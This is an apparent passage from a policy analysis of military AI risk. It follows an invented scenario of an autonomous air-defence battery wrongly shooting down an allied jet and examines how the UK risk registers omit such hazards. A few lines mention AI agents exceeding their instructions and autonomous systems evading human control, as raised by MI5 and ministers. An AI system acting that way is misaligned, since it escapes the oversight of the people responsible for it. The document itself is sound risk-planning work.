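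Exercises test whether people can use those capabilities together. In autumn 2025, Britain held Exercise PEGASUS, its largest ever pandemic exercise. Over three main days, it involved government departments, the devolved governments, Local Resilience Forums, businesses and charities. Its early findings fed into a pandemic strategy in March 2026, and officials aim to publish a full report in winter. It matters how quickly officials act on such findings. By June 2020, several months into a real pandemic, British officials had fully carried out only eight of the 22 recommendations from Cygnus, a 2016 influenza exercise.

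No public exercise on that scale has covered military AI. The best opportunity may be the national home defence exercise that the Cabinet Office says the government intends to hold. It is part of a programme to align military and civilian planning. The programme is also reviving the "War Books", Cold War manuals that set out what each department would do as a conflict approached. An accidental shootdown by an ally would suit the exercise, because the defence ministry would have to interpret the evidence while civilian departments dealt with the effects. The Cabinet Office is also setting up independent panels to examine plans for the crises with the widest impact. A panel could, for example, ask to see the radar analysts' night rota. The Cabinet Office ran a pilot in December 2025.

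### Warning signs and thresholds

A warning sign is useful only if someone has already decided how to respond. British forecasters do this for weather. They issued a red heat warning in June 2026, and in January the Cabinet Office sent emergency storm alerts to about 500,000 people in Cornwall and the Isles of Scilly.

Cedar's planner can set a threshold in the same way. Keeping aircraft and consular staff on standby for a week costs $400,000, in this invented example. If a wrong attack happened that week, the standby would save Cedar $20 million on average. It is worth paying for when the chance of a wrong attack is above

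$400,000 ÷ $20 million = 2%

During the standoff, Birch aircraft with people on board come within range of Alder's automatic batteries 50 times a week. At the planner's middle estimate of 1 wrong attack in 10,000 encounters, the chance of a wrong attack in a given week is about 0.5%, too low to justify the standby. If jamming makes a wrong attack ten times as likely, the weekly chance rises to 4.9%. So Cedar should start the standby when it detects jamming around batteries in automatic mode, rather than whenever batteries are in that mode.

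About 19 of every 20 standbys would still be unnecessary. For each wrong attack, Cedar would spend an average of about $8 million on standbys, which is less than the $20 million it would save. Ministers need to know this beforehand, because otherwise someone will probably raise the threshold after several false alarms.

The wrong-attack rate is so uncertain that the 2% threshold can't settle every case. At the lowest estimate, even jamming doesn't justify the standby, while at the highest, automatic mode alone is enough to justify it. The planner can respond by requiring stronger signs for more burdensome actions. A phone call to Alder takes almost no effort, so Cedar should make it as soon as a battery goes into automatic mode.

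### Learning from near misses

Better reporting, like that in civil aviation, could reduce that uncertainty. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes and near misses from American pilots and air traffic controllers. They can often avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation if they report it promptly. Investigators can therefore learn from events that killed nobody, which are much more common than crashes.

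Cedar could do the same with its own batteries, which run the same software as Alder's. Suppose its crews must approve each shot, and in 5,000 encounters they record no wrong attacks but ten cases in which the software mistook an aircraft for a missile. The clean record shows only that the wrong-attack rate is below about 1 in 1,700. The near misses say more. If crews fail to stop one such error in 50, the estimated rate is

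10 ÷ 5,000 ÷ 50 = 1 in 25,000

Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 52,000 to 1 in 14,000 if the figure for the crews is right. That is a fourfold range instead of a hundredfold one.

The same records show that in automatic mode, where no crew member stops the error, the rate of wrong attacks could approach the rate of misclassification, 1 in 500. Cedar would have learned this without any deaths and could warn Alder.

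Armed forces have reasons to keep reports of near misses secret. An enemy who knew what the software confused with a missile could exploit it, and an officer who reports a fault may delay her promotion. Allies could share the reports among themselves and publish only the number of reports and how long repairs took. The planner should record who receives each report, because a near miss won't change the risk register if the people who maintain it never hear about it.

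### When harm spreads within minutes

Evacuation flights and fuel reserves help after the fighting starts. In the worse version of Cedar's scenario, Alder's other batteries begin firing automatically when Birch retaliates, and one hits an airliner. If Cedar's crisis committee takes 90 minutes to assemble, it will meet too late to affect these events. Cedar and Alder would have to agree on preventive measures beforehand.

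The planner can use her chain of probabilities to compare such measures. At the middle wrong-attack rate, the five-year chance of sustained conflict is 0.29%. A hotline that halved the chance of retaliation would cut it to 0.14%. A second sensor that made wrong attacks ten times rarer would cut it to 0.03%, and both together would cut it to about 0.015%. The sensor would also save most of the jet crews, whom a hotline can't help.

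Alder could limit where, when and against what its batteries fire automatically, for example by setting a minimum target speed. A missile that flies at 1,000 metres per second and appears on radar 25 kilometres away arrives in 25 seconds, which is too short for a careful human check. A missile flying at 250 metres per second takes 100 seconds. Alder could therefore allow automatic fire only at objects faster than any crewed aircraft in the area, and require human approval for everything else. The battery would then have needed human approval to fire at the Birch jet. However, a slow missile might get through while an operator hesitates, and Alder has to decide whether it can accept that risk.

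Human authorisation is a safeguard only if the operator has time to examine the target, information that doesn't all come from the same software, and permission to refuse. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute and had learned to trust the system. Alder can test its operators by secretly inserting false targets into training and counting how many they reject, since an operator who approves them all adds delay without improving safety.

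After a mistaken attack, the other side needs a credible explanation quickly. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, American officials took almost 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, and the two governments set up a direct line the next year. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of nuclear accidents that could be misunderstood, and of unidentified objects on their missile warning systems. Alder and Birch could adapt that agreement to autonomous weapons by promising to report any unintended attack within, say, an hour, and to include the radar recording.

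A hotline helps only if people use it. On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. The missile killed no one, and India publicly admitted the mistake two days later. Pakistan complained that India hadn't informed it immediately, although the two armies have a hotline. Pakistan didn't retaliate, but this is only partly reassuring because the missile carried no warhead and the countries weren't in a crisis. In February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Cedar should therefore practise the call and arrange a second route through a neutral country.

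### What states have agreed

Some preventive measures work better if rivals accept the same limits. International humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026), so armed forces that use them must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. States haven't agreed on specific bans or limits for these weapons, despite more than ten years of talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. That treaty, adopted in 1980, has protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers.

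The talks made some progress in 2026. In September, 128 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The text set out elements of a possible agreement but left open whether the agreement would be binding. In October, 163 states backed a resolution on autonomous weapons in the General Assembly's disarmament committee, according to the campaign coalition's page *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Stop Killer Robots counted 156 votes in favour, 5 against and 8 abstentions the previous year.

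The convention's review conference then met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). Some delegations even objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference chose "develop" instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. A group of government experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

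Opinions differ on how much this achieved. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who called it a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, though the secretary-general had wanted one by the end of 2026. The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one. Both reactions are fair. States have moved from discussion to drafting, but all 128 parties to the convention must agree on the result, so any of the three opponents can block it.

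Supporters could write a treaty among themselves outside the convention, as other governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They would get stronger rules sooner, but the United States and Russia never joined those two treaties, and an agreement without the largest arms producers would do little to prevent a clash between those producers' weapons.

For the register, Cedar's planner should assume that no binding treaty will take effect in the next two years, and probably not for most of the next five. Even a strong treaty might leave Alder's battery in service. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. A battery designed to hit missiles would probably fall under the restrictions, so the specific restrictions, such as limits on when and where it can be used, matter more to Cedar than the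 ban.

Nuclear command is a separate dispute. In 2025, the General Assembly voted by 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. According to the United Nations record, six of the world's nine nuclear-armed states voted against the resolution. They were Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. Britain, France and the United States had declared in 2022 that they would keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so a vote against the resolution doesn't prove that a state wants machines to launch missiles. But with so many nuclear-armed states opposed, the resolution has little authority over the forces it was meant to restrain. A broader resolution on military AI passed by 167 to 5 the same year.

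Governments have also met outside the UN, at summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The first two were in The Hague in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries endorsed the summit's list of principles. The United States and China did not. The next summit is due in Nairobi in April 2027. According to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*, the United States doesn't consider the UN the right place to discuss military "superintelligence" either. Cedar would probably get a usable rule sooner by asking Alder and Birch for one than through these forums.

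### Signs, actions and owners for the shootdown

The planner can now add the measures to her entry. She gives each sign an action and an owner, so nobody has to work out who is responsible during the crisis.

| Sign | Action | Owner in Cedar |
|---|---|---|
| Alder sets a battery to fire automatically | Ask Alder when the setting expires, and put radar analysts on night duty | Defence ministry |
| Jamming affects a battery in automatic mode | Press Alder to restore human approval | Defence ministry |
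| The same jamming continues for an hour | Put evacuation aircraft and consular staff on standby | Foreign ministry |
| A crew in either country reports that the software mistook an aircraft for a missile | Check Cedar's own batteries within a day and revise the likelihood | Defence ministry |
| A battery fires at an unidentified aircraft | Save Cedar's radar data, and contact Alder and Birch within an hour | Duty minister, with the defence and foreign ministries |
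| Birch moves missiles towards the strait | Advise citizens to leave while the airport is open | Foreign ministry |
| Commercial ships avoid the strait for three days | Begin the agreed release of fuel reserves | Energy ministry |

The war game showed that the duty minister needs advance authority to release the radar data. She also needs a deputy with the same authority. Officials should practise the first hour at night and without notice, and record how long each step takes. If the analysts need three hours to interpret the recording, the promise of a call within an hour has to change, or Cedar has to hire more analysts.

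The entry also needs a review date. A yearly review would suit most of it, but the planner should reopen it at once after a software update, a serious near miss or a change in Alder's rules for automatic fire. A new scoring method would be another reason to reopen it. In Britain, the Cabinet Office expects to apply the lessons of its method review from 2027.

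## What existing registers capture, what they miss and why

Cedar's planner wrote her entry from scratch. A British planner would first check whether someone in government had already written one. She could search the published documents for each of the nine hazards of military AI, from attacks on the wrong target to lower barriers to using force.

The British government covers acute risks in its *National Risk Register* and slow ones in its *Chronic Risks Analysis*. The table compares both with Denise Garcia's chapter on military AI in the Global Challenges Foundation's 2026 review. "Named" means that the document mentions the hazard and connects it with the military use of AI. "Implied" means that it describes a consequence or a related cause that the hazard would fit. The register column combines the 2025 entries with the changes the government announced for 2026.

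| Hazard | National Risk Register | Chronic Risks Analysis | Garcia's chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the wrong target | Absent | Absent | Implied: systems fail in situations unlike their training data |
| Hasty approval of software's targets | Absent | Absent | Named |
| Jamming, deception and corrupted data | Implied: attacks on satellite signals that defence relies on | Implied: tampering with training data | Named |
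| Opposing systems that react to each other | Absent | Absent | Named |
| Error in nuclear warning or command | Implied: one state misreads another's intentions | Absent | Named |
| Autonomous drones in the hands of armed groups | Implied: malicious drones at airports | Implied: terrorists may use AI for more technical attacks | Implied: civilian AI is easy to adapt for military use |
| AI agent that exceeds its instructions | Implied: cyber attacks, with AI as the attacker's tool | Absent | Implied: software produces unpredictable outputs |
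| Arms racing | Absent | Named | Named |
| Lower barriers to using force | Absent | Absent | Named |

British officials named none of the nine hazards in the register and only one in the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, while Garcia named six. Some of these labels are debatable; a stricter reader would mark the AI agent as absent from the register, because the cyber entries describe attacks that somebody intends.

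The latest edition doesn't seem to have changed this. Defence Online (2026) reports that the UK government added seven risks, all of which the government mentions in its guide. None of them concerns weapons. Three are cyber attacks or failures affecting data infrastructure and water, and a fourth is a wider digital failure. The others are interference in democracy, disruption of the criminal justice system and accidental damage to the gas network.

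Garcia's chapter covers the most hazards, but it lacks details a planner would need for a register. For example, she warns that fast AI systems could push leaders to authorise responses before they fully understand a crisis, but she doesn't say which countries are involved, how likely this is or who should prepare for it. Providing those details wasn't her task. She also identifies the lack of a shared risk framework for military AI as a problem, because it leaves states without common standards for assessing the dangers.

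RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024), written for the US Department of Homeland Security under the 2022 act, falls between the two. It covers six dangers: nuclear war, pandemics, severe climate change, asteroids, supervolcanoes and AI. It treats AI partly as something that could make the other catastrophes worse, including nuclear war. British officials do not make this connection in their nuclear entry. But the assessment is about global catastrophes, so it would cover a mistaken shootdown only if the conflict spread very widely.

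### Nuclear miscalculation

The British entry closest to military AI covers nuclear miscalculation, and its wording has moved further from the subject. The Cabinet Office's 2023 version gave the immediate cause, a "false belief that an attack is imminent". The 2025 version describes the cause only as one state misunderstanding another's intentions, which is more general. Neither version mentions AI, warning systems or computers.

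Officials also narrowed the title. In 2023 it excluded conflicts involving the UK, and since 2025 it has excluded those involving the UK's allies too. Nine states have nuclear weapons, which makes 36 possible pairs of opponents. If "allies" means NATO members, the new title excludes every pair that includes Britain, France or the United States, leaving 15. It still covers a war between India and Pakistan, but not one between the United States and Russia or China.

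Some of the excluded wars may appear elsewhere. In a footnote to the 2025 register, the UK government says it holds a separate scenario, at a higher classification, for a nuclear attack on the UK mainland or British interests overseas. However, an exchange between American and Chinese forces in the Pacific might not hit any British interests. Going by the titles alone, it could fall outside both scenarios.

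When nuclear miscalculation fell from the 5–25% band to the 1–5% band in 2026, it also moved, surprisingly, into the same square of the chart as heatwaves and floods. In 2025 it had shared a square with severe space weather, extreme cold and an outbreak of a new infectious disease, all of which stayed where they were in 2026. Its impact score was 4 ("significant") in both years. The online page for the 2023 entry has "Impact 5" at the top, but so does the page on drones, so this is probably a label on the chart's axis and not the entry's score.

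A nuclear war can appear in the same square of a risk matrix as a heatwave because officials score mainly domestic harm, even when the event happens abroad. Readers who don't know this could easily conclude that the government thinks a limited nuclear war would be about as bad as a flood.

### Attacks by other states

Three entries in the 2025 register describe wars. In the first, a state with a large, advanced military launches an air and land assault on a British partner outside NATO. In the second, a hostile state invades a NATO ally or attacks British forces abroad, and the crisis continues after NATO responds. The third is a conventional missile and cyber attack on the UK mainland or overseas territories. It targets infrastructure rather than population centres, but would probably kill civilians.

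All three wars start with a deliberate attack, not with an accident such as two patrol vessels misreading each other. None of the scenarios mentions drones or autonomous weapons, although Russia and Ukraine have used drones on a vast scale. A planner could still use the entries to prepare for casualties, refugees and gas shortages after an accidental war. But the response capabilities listed for the first two include only ways to contain and deter an aggressor, such as military force and sanctions. In an accidental war, Britain might also need to persuade both sides that nobody had meant to start it, and sanctions would be a poor way to do that.

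The first of these wars, an attack on a non-NATO partner, was also among the likeliest events on the 2025 matrix. Officials put it in the top likelihood band, above 25%, with a "moderate" impact. The UK government's 2026 guide lists it without a matrix number, like the other two wars, so it seems to have lost its public score. Autonomous weapons would probably be used in any such war. Officials apparently consider one quite likely without describing how the weapons might fail.

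The 2026 guide does consider escalation. It warns that hostile acts short of war, such as cyber attacks on power grids, sabotage of undersea cables and pipelines, and disinformation, make it more likely that events could push the UK "rapidly into crisis and conflict". An autonomous weapon firing by mistake could have the same effect, and officials could add it to the list in a few words.

The entry on attacks against satellites comes closest to describing how a weapon might go wrong. It notes that defence operations depend on satellite signals for position, navigation and timing, and it lists technology to counter jamming among the responses. But the scenario then describes how losing those signals would affect food, water and finance, and doesn't cover what a drone might hit after losing its position.

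### Drones over airports

*Malicious drone incident*, in the Cabinet Office's 2023 register, is mostly about civilian drones. It begins with the rules for registering them and the ban on flying near airports without permission, then describes the sightings at Gatwick in December 2018, which closed the airport for more than a day.

The trade publication Unmanned Airspace reproduced the assumptions behind the airport scenario. The airport is as busy as before the pandemic, the drone operator is malicious, and no other major event happens at the same time. Police with specialised equipment respond, then try to identify the culprit, for example by examining a drone they have brought down.

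That is a sensible plan for one person with a drone near a runway, but its assumptions fail for an armed group that launches dozens of autonomous drones, perhaps alongside another attack. Police would have no radio link to jam or to trace to a pilot. Catching the culprits afterwards would still matter, but airports would also need a way to stop many drones within minutes.

In 2025, UK officials removed the matrix from the only entry devoted to drones. The government lists the removal among its main changes but doesn't explain it there. The numbered list of risks jumps from 21, an aviation collision, to 23, a disruption of space services. Officials may have thought that a score would help an attacker, or they may have been revising the assessment as drones improved. Readers lost the score while Russia and Ukraine were showing how much damage drones could do.

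### AI as a chronic risk

The AI entry in the UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* focuses on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, although it adds that many of the risks apply more widely. It discusses biased decisions, job losses, fraud, child sexual abuse material and disinformation. It also warns that someone could corrupt an AI system's training data, but doesn't connect this with weapons.

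Officials mention armed forces only once, in a sentence about the long term. They warn that as countries seek economic and military advantages, "an AI arms race may ensue", which would make it harder to agree on how to manage misuse. This is the only harm they foresee from an arms race, and they don't mention rushed testing.

Each entry ends with a diagram of example connections to other risks. Of the seven in the AI diagram, five lead to other chronic risks, such as fraud and organised crime, and two lead to acute ones, namely cyber attacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks. The label on the CBRN arrow is about using AI to design biological weapons, not about nuclear war. No arrow leads to nuclear miscalculation or to any of the wars in the register. The diagram only gives examples, so this omission may reflect a lack of space rather than a failure to see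 the connection.

The entry on state threats doesn't fill this gap because it defines them as hostile acts by foreign governments that "fall short of direct armed conflict". It predicts that states will use AI for surveillance and disinformation, and says the risk of future conflict may lead them to plant cyber weapons in important British sites. The entry on terrorism predicts that AI will help with cyber attacks, disinformation and the design of biological weapons, and possibly with other technical methods later. It also says attackers have used blades or blunt weapons in almost 80% of terrorist attacks in the UK since 2018, which may explain why it doesn't treat autonomous drones as urgent.

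Each of these boundaries makes sense on its own. The AI entry is about general-purpose models, the state threats entry covers only threats short of war, and the war entries start with an attack and leave out its cause. Military AI that helps turn a crisis into a war belongs partly to all three, but none of them covers it.

Dan Jarvis's February 2026 answer on loss of control, available on Parallel Parliament, left a similar gap. He cited two documents, but only the technology department's AI risk register covers the subject. The AI entry in the other, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, mentions that progress could outpace safety measures but doesn't discuss systems that escape human control.

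Another question, also on Parallel Parliament, was about how the government coordinates its preparations for loss of control over AI. Kanishka Narayan, a minister in the technology department, replied in March that many experts take the possibility seriously, and pointed to research by the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. Research is necessary, but it doesn't provide a plan for a hospital or a defence headquarters to follow when a system misbehaves.

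In October 2025, Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, included autonomous AI systems that might evade human control among potential future threats, according to the House of Lords Library. He said he wasn't forecasting a Hollywood film. MI5, the government's technology department and its AI institute were therefore all considering the problem while the public register had no scenario for it.

### Which explanations hold up

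One possible explanation is that officials deliberately exclude military uses when they assess AI, and there is good evidence that they sometimes do. A 2023 British government assessment of generative AI left military risks out of its scope. The definition of state threats excludes war, and the focus on frontier models excludes most guns and missiles. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is similarly limited to general-purpose AI, which excludes a ship's cannon that follows radar rules.

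But this can't be the whole explanation. According to Jarvis, the technology department's AI risk register includes defence. The National Risk Register doesn't exclude war, and officials could add a sentence about warning software to the nuclear entry without changing any definition.

Secrecy is also well documented. The footnote about a nuclear attack proves that at least one hidden scenario exists and that officials can acknowledge a scenario without revealing its content, which they haven't done for autonomous weapons.

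How much should a reader infer from their silence? Suppose she starts out thinking that there is a 50% chance of a classified entry on autonomous weapons, and that officials would mention such an entry publicly half the time. After finding no mention, she should lower her estimate to

(0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 33%

If she thinks officials would mention it only one time in ten, her estimate falls only to about 47%. The public register is therefore weak evidence about the classified one.

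Secrecy could explain why a scenario about a weakness in British air defences is missing, but it doesn't easily explain the absence of the hazard behind the Patriot shootdowns, since the Ministry of Defence published a detailed account of one of them in 2004.

A 2024 National Academies report documents the lack of a clear owner in the United States. It found that American officials assess nuclear risks within separate agencies, which may suit each agency's needs but limits any wider view of what contributes to the overall risk. A contributor such as AI in a foreign warning system could be missed because the people who study AI, foreign missiles and nuclear strategy may work in different places.

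For Britain, the same explanation is an inference from the published list of lead departments, none of which is clearly responsible for this work. The two ministers' answers also suggest that the government treats AI as the technology department's subject, though neither question was about weapons specifically. The technology department can list a hazard in its own register, but it doesn't run the nuclear entry and can't order the armed forces to practise a response.

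A lack of evidence does not seem to be the main reason the register omits military AI risks. The admission rules do require some evidence, but no public document records that a department proposed such a risk and had it rejected on those grounds. The published entries offer only a rough check, but if evidence were the main obstacle, the best-documented hazards should have entered the register first. The register omits both attacks on the wrong target, which have killed allied airmen and led to official inquiries, and clashes between opposing autonomous systems, which nobody has publicly documented in war. But it includes and scores nuclear miscalculation, which has never caused a nuclear strike.

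This check is not decisive, because severity matters too. A nuclear war should need less evidence to be included in a register than an accident that kills two people. Lack of evidence probably explains why officials haven't scored risks such as arms racing separately. It is a weaker reason for not mentioning AI in the background to an existing entry, which wouldn't require them to estimate anything.

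The focus on domestic harm is the best-documented explanation, since the UK government states it as a scoring rule. It accounts well for the omission of mistaken attacks and hasty approval of targets in foreign wars, where few of the victims would be British. It doesn't explain why the nuclear entry lacks causes, because that event already meets the domestic-harm rule. It also doesn't explain why accidents at home are left out. If an air-defence battery guarding a British city shot down an airliner, all the harm would be domestic.

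Comparing military AI with cyber attacks helps separate some of these explanations. In the same documents, officials readily discuss how AI could help a hostile state attack British computers, so they can't be uninterested in AI or unwilling to discuss foreign governments. But unlike military AI, cyber attacks happen constantly, harm people in Britain and have owners in many departments. This suggests that evidence, domestic harm and ownership matter in combination, though the comparison can't show how much each contributes.

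Garcia's chapter can't help choose between these explanations, because each of them would predict its wider coverage. Garcia has no secrets to protect, no department to answer to, no duty to put harm to Britain first and no need to produce scores.

The division between acute and chronic risks is also documented, and it has had a visible effect. Officials put the AI arms race in one document and nuclear miscalculation in the other, and didn't link them. The division doesn't make such gaps inevitable, since the same analysts did connect AI with cyber and biological attacks. A duty introduced in 2026 requires risk owners to show how chronic risks affect acute events, which should help. Outsiders will be able to judge whether it has worked by checking if a later edition of the nuclear entry mentions warning software. The government also plans to publish another *Chronic Risks Analysis* before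 the end of this Parliament, which could last until 2029.

The most awkward explanation is that governments don't like to describe their own weapons as hazards. The published entries are consistent with this. An adversary attacks first in every war scenario, Britain and its allies are bystanders in the nuclear scenario, and state threats come from foreign governments by definition. The American intelligence agencies' Annual Threat Assessment has a similar limit because it is meant to describe what others might do to the United States.

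This pattern has innocent explanations. Engineers already record the hazards of British weapons in their own logs, and a threat assessment is meant to cover threats from others. British officials also don't generally avoid their own failings. The register includes the accidental release of a pathogen from a laboratory and an accident at a civil nuclear site, and in 2026 they added severe disruption of the criminal justice system, which the government runs. Weapons may be a special case because admitting a fault in them can help an enemy as well as embarrass ministers.

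No public document shows that officials left out a British weapon for this reason, and they would be unlikely to write it down. The best evidence would be a record of the Cabinet Office rejecting a department's proposal, with the reasons. Until someone publishes one, reluctance is a plausible guess and should carry less weight than the written rules on secrecy, scope and domestic harm.

### How officials could defend the register

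The public register is only an extract of a classified assessment, which Local Resilience Forums use for their own planning. An entry that the public can't read may therefore still reach a fire chief or a hospital manager. But the scenario for a nuclear attack has a higher classification than the rest, and a scenario about faults in British or allied weapons might well be classified at that level too. The people who would deal with the consequences might then never see it.

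A second defence is that the UK government never meant the register to be complete. It says it aims for a range of risks "representative of the risk landscape", which planners can use whatever the cause of an emergency. If an autonomous air-defence battery shot down an airliner over Britain, the emergency services would already know from the existing entry on an aviation collision what kind of wreckage and casualties to expect, so a second entry with the same consequences would waste their time.

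Siân Berry (2026), a Green MP, disputed this sort of argument in a letter about a different omission, Britain's dependence on foreign technology companies. She argued that the existing entries on cyber attacks were not close enough, because preventing a supplier from cutting off a service or using it for spying requires different measures from preventing an ordinary cyber attack.

Officials already add a scenario when it needs significantly different planning, and an autonomous air-defence battery shooting down an airliner also meets that condition. Somebody would have to switch off every battery with the same software, preferably within minutes, whereas investigators can take months to find the cause of a collision between two airliners.

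In practice, officials also separate risks by cause. The 2025 register has three entries for the loss of gas supplies: a conventional attack, a cyber attack and an infrastructure failure. All three would leave households cold, but guarding a pipeline and securing its computers are jobs for different people. In 2026, officials added a fourth gas entry, for accidental damage to the transmission network, and separated cyber attacks on water from other failures of the water supply. Given that four causes of a gas shortage each have their own entry, it's hard to justify leaving out a sentence on the cause of a war.

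The strongest defence is that plans for shared consequences will work even if nobody has named the cause. Cedar's shootdown is a good way to test this. If Britain were in Cedar's position, its planners would find much of what they needed in the 2025 register:

| Consequence of the shootdown | Nearest British entry | Likelihood in 2025 | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ships avoid the strait and fuel prices rise | Disruption to global oil trade routes | 1–5% | 3 |
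| Thousands of citizens come home | Reception of British nationals arriving from overseas | 5–25% | 3 |
| Birch attacks computer networks | Cyber attacks on infrastructure | 5–25% | 3 |
| Alder asks for proof that the shot was an accident | None | – | – |
| Engineers must check batteries with the same software | None | – | – |

The entry on returning nationals is especially useful. It assumes that many destitute or vulnerable people arrive within three to four weeks, and that local authorities may not know how many need help, or what kind, until they land. Councils could use that plan almost unchanged for Cedar's 12,000 citizens, even though software had caused the crisis.

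This defence fails for the last two rows. The register contains no instruction to keep a radar analyst on duty, decide who may release a secret recording or find out which British weapons share an ally's software. These tasks have to be done in the first hours, when an evacuation may still be avoidable. A planner who worked only from the consequences in the register would have beds and blankets ready for returning evacuees, but nobody to answer Alder's call.
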